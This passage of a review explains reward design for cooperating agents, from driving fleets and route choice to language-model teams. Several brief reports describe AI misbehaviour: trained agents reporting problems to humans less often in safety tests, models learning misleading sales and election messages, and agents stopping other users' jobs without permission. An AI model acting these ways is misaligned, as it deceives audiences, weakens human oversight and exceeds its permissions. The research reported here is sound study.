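The first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. Angles fixed around 0° make a car slightly hostile to its neighbours as often as slightly helpful, so its reward is close to a selfish one. Yet these cars did 10 points better than selfish cars at the intersection and 22 points worse at the tollgate. Something besides the balance of interests must have had a large effect, perhaps the extra networks that CoPO trains or the random angles themselves. CoPO's 18-point gain at the intersection therefore doesn't reliably measure the effect of sharing reward.

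Peng and colleagues attribute the complete failure of the all-cars average to credit assignment, since one car's behaviour hardly affects the average. But the incentive may also have been wrong. A car collects this reward only while it is on the road, and new cars keep arriving to generate more of it. A car that parks somewhere harmless can therefore keep collecting a share of the others' progress, while one that reaches its destination stops collecting. Peng and colleagues argue that maximising every car's return also maximises the total, because the returns add up to it. However, a parked car can increase its own return by taking a share from the others without adding to the total.

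Peng and colleagues show crashes and efficiency only in charts scaled between the lowest and highest results. CoPO did best on both and improved safety substantially. Wizwand's *Multi-agent Navigation on Intersection environment 30 initialized agents*, a benchmark listing from March 2026, gives the following figures from a later test of the intersection with 30 cars.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Efficiency score |
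|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 70.0% | 18.0% | 42.7 |
| CoPO | 75.2% | 16.4% | 49.2 |
| COIN, a newer method | 88.8% | 3.9% | 68.6 |

CoPO beats selfish cars by only 5 points here, mostly because the selfish cars did better than in 2021. CoPO also reduces collisions only slightly.

CoPO cars coped better than selfish cars with unfamiliar partners, though not everywhere. The Arena experiments didn't test this. When Peng and colleagues replaced a quarter of the cars at the tollgate with cars following hand-written rules, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 43.6% for selfish cars but only from 86.1% to 85.7% for CoPO cars. In the parking lot, with three-quarters of the cars replaced, the CoPO cars' success rate fell to 38.5%, below the selfish cars' 49.7%.

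### Fleets among human drivers

Automated cars will also choose routes through cities alongside human drivers. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for studying this. Each simulated day, every driver picks one of a few routes, and a traffic simulator calculates the travel times. The simulated human drivers favour routes they have found quick. Once their habits settle, some of them switch to automated cars that use reinforcement learning.

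RouteRL lets researchers choose among six kinds of fleet, whose reward weights come from *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025). The paper's experiment used an earlier program and the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Of 1,200 drivers, 377 switched to automated cars. The table shows what each car learned to minimise and how average travel times changed. A minus sign means shorter trips, and each figure is an average over three runs.

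| Fleet | Quantity each car minimises | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social | 0.5 × own time + 0.5 × everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Collaborative | 0.5 × own time + 0.5 × fleet's average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | 2 × own time − humans' average | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
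| Malicious | −1 × humans' average | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four fleets had almost the same effect, although one aimed to help other drivers and another to hinder them. This is because one car's choice barely changes an average taken over many cars. Suppose a shortcut saves a car 10 seconds and delays other drivers by 60 seconds in total. If the average covers 300 cars (another invented figure), the average travel time rises by 50/300, or 0.17 seconds. Taking the shortcut lowers a social car's cost by 5 through its own travel time and raises it by 0.08 through the average, so the car takes the shortcut, as a selfish car would.

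An altruistic car has an incentive to avoid the shortcut, because taking it increases the average travel time. But the car has to learn this from a 0.17-second change in the average, which hundreds of other drivers also affect. The altruistic fleet made traffic 7% slower overall, even though its reward measured only overall travel time. Tumer and colleagues' drivers had the same difficulty when their reward was the system's score.

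The malicious fleet slowed the human drivers down, especially after they began adapting to it. Its cars often took a long route that had priority at a busy junction, which could hold up everyone else. Akman and colleagues interpret this as a strategy. But cars that had learned nothing would also take long routes more often, so some of the delay could come from poor learning. A fleet that chose routes at random would help separate the two explanations, but the six fleets they tested didn't include one.

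Results also depend on the city. In a RouteRL example using part of Cologne, 40 malicious cars among 100 drivers arrived sooner and slowed the human drivers. In Manhattan, automated cars did better than human drivers under every behaviour tested, but Akman and colleagues found that this advantage shrank when the automated cars' share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%.

The fleet's goal matters much more when one operator chooses all the routes. In *Social impact of CAVs*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between two roads across a bottleneck. The operator knew the travel times and could predict the humans' choices, so it could plan the best split without learning each car's effect.

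When the fleet was small, a selfish operator sent every car down one road and a social operator sent every car down the other. The selfish fleet gained time at the humans' expense, while the social fleet gave up time to improve traffic as a whole. When the selfish fleet was large, both the fleet and the humans travelled faster, and the humans gained more. This is probably because a large fleet suffers from its own congestion, which gives its operator a reason to spread the cars out. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) studies the broader idea that cooperation can emerge among vehicles that pursue their own interests.

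### Charging cars for the delay they cause

A designer can avoid the dilution in the social reward by adding up the delays a car causes instead of averaging them. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this on a two-road network where the selfish equilibrium is also the best outcome for everyone. Cars trained on a selfish reward failed to find it. Across three learning algorithms, automated cars averaged 62–66 seconds and human drivers 64–70. When the reward also included each car's effect on all other drivers, the averages fell to 58–59 seconds for automated cars and 51–52 for human drivers. The correction therefore helped the cars learn, even though their interests did not conflict with those of other drivers.

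Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used RouteRL to test a similar reward on real street maps:

reward = −own travel time − β × total delay caused to others.

Rerunning the day without the car and comparing everyone else's travel times shows how much delay the car causes them. Setting β to 0 gives the selfish reward, and setting it to 1 gives exactly the difference reward if the system's score is minus the total travel time.

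In Ingolstadt, Germany, 40% of the 1,035 vehicles were switched to automated driving. With the selfish reward, the remaining human drivers were 1.7% slower than before the switch. With the correction (β = 0.1), they were 1.1% slower, and the gain for all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The automated cars were 3.74% faster with the selfish reward and 3.79% faster with the correction. With three runs and a spread of about 0.7 points, that difference is too small to show that the correction also benefits the automated cars.

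Larger corrections made overall travel times worse, at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in the French town of Provins. This is surprising because β = 1 aligns each car's incentive with total travel time. One possible reason is that removing one car from a detailed simulation slightly changes the timing at many junctions, and the measured delay adds up these chance gains and losses over hundreds of vehicles. Tumer and colleagues' simple road had far fewer of these chance effects, which may be why the full difference reward worked so well there.

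The correction also requires a lot of computation, about 4.1 million extra simulations for 414 automated cars over 10,000 days of training. Psarou and colleagues cut this to about 2.5 million by correcting the rewards of only the 40% of cars whose routes seemed to affect traffic most. This left human drivers 1.25% slower than before.

However, correcting the reward for only some cars can put them at a disadvantage. When only the most influential 10% received the corrected reward, they became 0.2% slower than before the switch, while the other automated cars became 4.2% faster. Owners of the corrected cars would have a reason to turn the correction off.

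### The same warning, the same road

Congestion can also arise when every agent has a good reason to avoid it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of a GPT language model a daily choice between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The copies were not retrained during the experiment, but each saw its own results from the previous five days.

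Only the daily message differed between the four conditions.

| Message to every agent | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others might follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road. When giving their reasons, they often said that other drivers would switch, but hardly any did, so the other road stayed nearly empty. All ten groups were still stuck when Ezaki and colleagues extended the experiment to 100 days.

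With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switches alone cuts its trip from 95 minutes to 26 and saves the other drivers 69 minutes in total. Selfish and difference rewards therefore both favour switching, so these agents didn't face a social dilemma, and the jam is not a Nash equilibrium. The jam arose because near-identical policies responded to the same message in the same way, much as the racing drones that had trained alone all took the same line into the first gate.

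Similar policies don't always cause a jam, since the same model stayed close to an even split with the tip alone. The warning's effect also varied between models. It added only 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled permanently on one road. Letting the original model reason before answering cut the average trip under the warning to 70–75 minutes. But at its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck even without the warning.

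Making the agents respond differently from one another shortened trips. In groups of 20 where every agent saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes. When five agents received the tip and warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes, because their reluctance to switch offset the others' eagerness to do so. Giving the warning to all 20 raised the average to 95 minutes.

In groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the less crowded road and others avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly used the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80.

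## Language-model teams trained on shared, individual or competitive reward

A language model can be a reinforcement-learning agent. It observes the text so far, and its action is to choose the next token (a word or part of a word). Its policy gives a probability for every possible token. The reward usually comes at the end of an attempt, when a program checks the answer or runs the code.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When several agents produce an attempt together, the designer has to choose whether to use one advantage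 for all their tokens or a separate one for each agent's tokens.

### Paying for the team's best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of identical language models with no leader, no assigned roles and no turn order. Each agent works on its own copy of the problem and chooses when to message its teammates and when to read their messages. All agents receive the same reward:

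R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used).

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a team succeeds after using half its token allowance, every agent gets 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it succeeds with its last token, every agent gets 0.75, and if it fails, every agent gets 0. Token use lowers the reward only when the team succeeds, because otherwise a failing team could gain by giving up early.

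Leaving out the token cost, the table compares this reward with a sum and an average over the agents.

| Agents with the correct answer | Best answer | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Four of four | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Eight of eight | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Jha and colleagues reject summing the agents' scores because a larger team would get a higher reward just for being larger. An average would depend on how many agents are right, which would give agents a reason to work alone first and then debate until they all agreed. When only the best answer counts, three agents can spend the whole attempt gathering information for the fourth without lowering the team's reward.

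For each problem, eight teams make independent attempts. Suppose two succeed and receive a reward of 0.9 each, while six fail and receive 0. The average is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, so every token from a successful team has an advantage of 1.73 and every token from a failed team has an advantage of −0.58. A useless message in a successful team gets the same credit as the message that solved the problem. The method relies on many comparisons to correct such errors, since behaviour that is equally common in successful and failed teams is neither reinforced nor discouraged on average.

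### When silence pays

In one of the two tasks, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams in which each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

Agents trained on individual reward increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. An agent already has its own number, so sending it helps only the others and uses tokens. If every agent waits, none can complete the list. This is a public-goods dilemma, like cleaning the river in Cleanup.

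All four agents run on the same network, but this doesn't remove the conflict, because the algorithm adjusts each agent's messages according to that agent's own reward. When a message helps its recipients, their rewards rise, which reinforces whatever the recipients wrote instead of the message that helped them. The network therefore doesn't learn that an agent's silence hurts the other copies.

In the other task, the agents search for an exit in a tree of 391 rooms. Messages helped here too, since turning them off under the shared reward cut the success rate by 19 percentage points. But teams with individual reward did about as well as teams with shared reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone, so teammates' reports help it earn its own reward.

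That explains why agents read messages, but not why they keep sending them. The search ends when the first agent reaches the exit, so a helpful report could make the sender lose its reward. An agent may gain by claiming a branch if this keeps others out. The searching agents had also first trained on examples that included messages, unlike the number-sharing agents, so the selfish searchers may have kept a habit that their reward would not have taught them.

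The experiments used small models and only one training run per condition. A gap of 80 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the similar results in the search task could change with more runs. The number-sharing policy also worked in some teams larger than those it was trained in. With eight agents, it succeeded more than 20 times as often as a policy trained to imitate successful teams, but with sixteen, every method performed poorly.

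### One score for a whole organisation

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used shared reward on a much larger scale. A single 120-billion-parameter model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, whom the chief executive hires for each task. The agents share files and a message board. The model trained in 147 environments, many with long tasks in software, finance and research.

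Avalon-M1's team reward is the total its agents earn before a time limit, minus small penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows. Every token from every agent gets the same advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Like the s³ reward, this total normally counts each success once. A sum would count one success several times in s³, because all the agents can submit the same answer. Avalon-M1's environments instead reward an agent when its action achieves something, such as a higher portfolio value.

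The time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. Without it, one agent working for eight hours could earn as much as eight agents working for one hour. The limit started at two hours and rose to just over five during training.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, a team with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs but fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two other models, which had not trained in such teams, did worse in the team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, so the teamwork tools alone do not explain the gains.

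Much of the improvement came from doing more work. A single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain, and picking the best of eight independent attempts gave similar average scores. The team's clearer advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed.

The proportion of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose during training, from 40% to 67%. In safety tests, agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but they became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training did not reward reports to people outside the organisation, but they did not test that explanation.

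### Adding a reward for each role

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, combined a team reward with a local reward for each agent's own job:

reward = α × team reward + local reward.

They set α to 1 without tuning it. In their coding team, one agent writes a program, another writes tests for it, and both revise their work for up to four turns. The team reward is the fraction of official tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its program's pass rate. The tester's local reward is the fraction of its tests that a known correct program passes.

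Suppose the coder's program passes 60% of the official tests, and the correct program passes 90% of the tester's tests. The coder gets a team reward of 0.6 plus a local reward of 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The tester gets the same team reward plus a local reward of 0.9, for a total of 1.5. The coder's two rewards measure nearly the same thing, so combining team and local rewards matters mainly for the tester. If the tester received only its local reward, it could do well by writing trivial tests, because a correct program passes those too. The team reward gives it a reason to write tests that expose the coder's mistakes.

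The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid.

| Set-up | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 |
| Team, untrained | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 |
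| Team, new method, one network per role | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 |

The new method has an agent write four alternatives at one point in a conversation and compares their rewards. Ordinary GRPO compares outputs from conversations that have already diverged, so an agent can get credit for being in an easier position. The last two rows therefore show the effect of fairer comparisons. Zhao and colleagues don't vary α in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show how much each reward contributed.

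The agents also needed to train together. On Plan-Path with a smaller model, two agents that had trained separately solved 16% of problems as a team, while two that had trained together solved 96%. When the researchers swapped the jointly trained agents' roles, the figure dropped to 6%.

### Being right and agreeing

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, did vary the mixture. Four small language models answered a multiple-choice science question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers and the reasons for them. The reward combined two scores:

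reward = α × individual correctness + (1 − α) × correct consensus.

Individual correctness is the fraction of agents that choose the right answer. Correct consensus is the fraction that choose the most common answer if that answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. All four agents receive the same reward even when α is 1, so both scores are team rewards, despite the name "individual correctness".

The two scores can differ only when the most common answer is wrong, because when it is right, the agents that agree with it are exactly the agents that are right. In the table, A is the right answer.

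| Answers | Individual correctness | Correct consensus | Equal blend (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B, B, B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B, B, B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one agent gives the correct answer, A, while the others answer B, individual correctness rises from 0 to 0.25 but the consensus reward stays at 0. The lone agent loses no consensus reward by dissenting, because joining the wrong majority would also earn 0. Persuasion earns more under consensus. If the lone agent persuades two teammates, the team's score rises by 0.75 under consensus and by 0.5 under individual correctness.

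With ordinary shared advantages, the teams' final reward averaged 0.84 under consensus, 0.90 under the blend and 0.92 under individual correctness. These figures don't show which reward helped the agents learn most, because the same answers never score lower under individual correctness than under consensus. A fair comparison would score every team by the same measure, preferably on new questions. Each run trained on one question and measured reward on that same question, and there were only ten questions.

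### Does each agent need its own credit?

COSAC is mainly designed to work out each agent's credit from a shared reward. In one attempt, four agents had to say which material spreads out to fill a larger container. Two correctly answered air and two answered water, so the team got a reward of 0.5. The ordinary method gave all four answers an advantage of −0.016, which made both the right and wrong answers slightly less likely. COSAC gave the two right answers advantages of +0.040 and +0.138, and the two wrong ones −0.109 each.

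To do this, it fits a simple statistical model of how the team's reward depends on each agent's choice. It also samples how later agents would respond if an earlier one had chosen differently. An agent's credit is the reward the model predicts after the agent's choice minus the reward it predicts before that choice. This is closely related to the difference reward for drivers.

COSAC raised the team's average reward over training from 0.66 to 0.72 under consensus, from 0.69 to 0.75 under the blend and from 0.74 to 0.76 under individual correctness. Under individual correctness, however, the ordinary method ended training slightly ahead, at 0.92 against 0.90. With ten questions, differences of this size are uncertain.

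To estimate individual credit, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) replaces one message, lets the rest of the team continue from there, and measures how the reward changes. This needs no model of the reward, but Deshmukh and colleagues point out that every rerun requires another reward evaluation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead approximates what would have happened without an agent, because rerunning long texts takes too much compute.

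*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to divide a team's score among its agents. An agent's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the team could have formed. Suppose a planner alone scores 0, a coder alone scores 4, and together they score 10. The planner adds 0 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 3. The coder adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 7. The shares add up to the team's score, and an agent that makes no difference gets nothing.

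In *LangMARL* (2026), replacing individual credit with one shared reward clearly lowered performance in a cooking game and in a task where a row of pistons moves a ball. The developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that directs the others. According to Zarov and colleagues, they did so because it was unclear which agent deserved credit and training was unstable. Avalon-M1's agents, by contrast, all trained together on one signal and improved. However, Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, so their result shows that a shared signal can be enough but leaves open whether individual credit would work better.

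The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. COSAC's science teams made 8 attempts per update, while Avalon-M1 started with 3,200 (200 groups of 16). As in the simplified calculation for Dota 2, noise from teammates matters less with more data to average over. Team size matters too. In a simulated choice task, the shared signal did slightly better than COSAC in teams of two, but COSAC did better in teams of ten. When all methods had the same number of reward evaluations, the rerun method did worst at every team size because it used many of them for reruns.

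There is stronger evidence that individual credit speeds up learning than that it improves final results. In a test on ten programming problems, COSAC raised the average reward during training from 0.87 to 0.95, but it reached the same final reward as the comparison method in 22 of 30 paired runs. One problem, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the improvement. COSAC also used a learning rate four times as high, to make up for its smaller advantage values.

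### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also lead one agent to do nearly all the team's work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, an earlier system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on mathematics problems. Both receive the same reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoner often wrote nothing or just repeated the planner.

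The researchers measured the influence of an agent's turn by hiding it from the model and checking how much the next turn changed. The reasoner's influence fell towards zero during training, while the planner's grew. The team's score on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised it only to 75.6%.

The reasoner gains nothing by idling, so this isn't free-riding in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's weight by the number of turns in the conversation. A turn in a correct two-turn conversation has a weight of 1/2, compared with 1/4 in a correct four-turn conversation. Training therefore reinforces turns in short conversations more strongly, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short.

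They add that a short conversation also gets a smaller penalty than a long one if both attempts fail, but under their formula it gets a larger penalty, because the larger weight applies to penalties as well. The bias towards short conversations should therefore be strongest when most attempts succeed.

Their remedy removes this division and gives each step extra credit for its influence on the next one. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when this helps. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. On one of the tests, the score fell from 62.5% to 55.0% when the researchers put the division back, and to 52.5% when they instead removed the credit for influence. Both changes seem to have helped, although some of the tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30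 questions, so the improvement there from 13.3% to 20.0% is two more correct answers.

The agents in s³ stayed silent because their individual reward gave them a reason to withhold their numbers, and a shared reward fixed this. ReMA had a different problem, which changing who received the reward could not have fixed because the reward was already shared.

### Winning over an audience

Some language models train against rivals rather than with teammates. SPIRAL, which Zhao and colleagues list among earlier work, trains one model by self-play in zero-sum games. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

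In each contest, the model writes two messages from the same source, such as a product description or a news article. Another language model plays twenty people with different personalities, who each say which message they prefer. Training makes the model more likely to write the message the majority chose and discards the other. This is a match-level reward, because it depends only on which message wins. A second version of the training, shown in the table, also teaches the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

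| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Misleading" here means misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation. Such behaviour became more common in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media posts.

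The increases look larger in relative terms. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189%, but from a base of 1.7%. Its misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, or about 4 more out of 1,024. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training, and the first is a gain in win rate, not in sales. The gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

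The contest is zero-sum between the two messages, but deception harms the audience, whose interests affect the result only through its preferences. A false claim that makes a product more appealing therefore helps a message win unless the audience detects it.

A model rewarded for the audience's rating of a single message would also have a reason to exaggerate, so the experiment doesn't show that rivalry was necessary for the deception. El and Zou could have tested this by training another group of models on such ratings and comparing how often each group misled the audience. Adding a penalty for false claims would test whether the model can keep its higher win rate without deception.

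### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody has trained them on a team or individual reward for the task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave existing models requests from several users who had to share a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had a list of computing jobs, and their shared budget couldn't cover every job. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible total.

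| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving every user | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

The separate agents often did too little instead of fighting over the budget. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the proportion that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also did worse when they spent tokens on jobs they never finished. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen more often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

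The arrangements in the table differ in two ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual or shared reward. The single agent serves all users, and it also sees every request and makes every decision itself. Its advantage could come from the broader goal, the extra information or not having to coordinate. A cleaner test would keep the separate agents and tell each one to maximise the total value for all users. This would still vary the instructions, not the reward, and wouldn't show what the agents would learn from either reward.

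Paliskara and colleagues' attempts to improve the teams suggest that conflicting goals weren't the only cause. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving 4 or 8 users did better than the single agent, even though each user still had a separate agent. However, the leader also brought a group goal into the team, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of goals from that of coordination.

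Another setting, a fully booked clinic, gives clearer evidence. Each agent acting for an urgent patient had to find that patient an appointment and rebook any patients who were displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The researchers then told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and complete the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3%, although each agent still served one patient.
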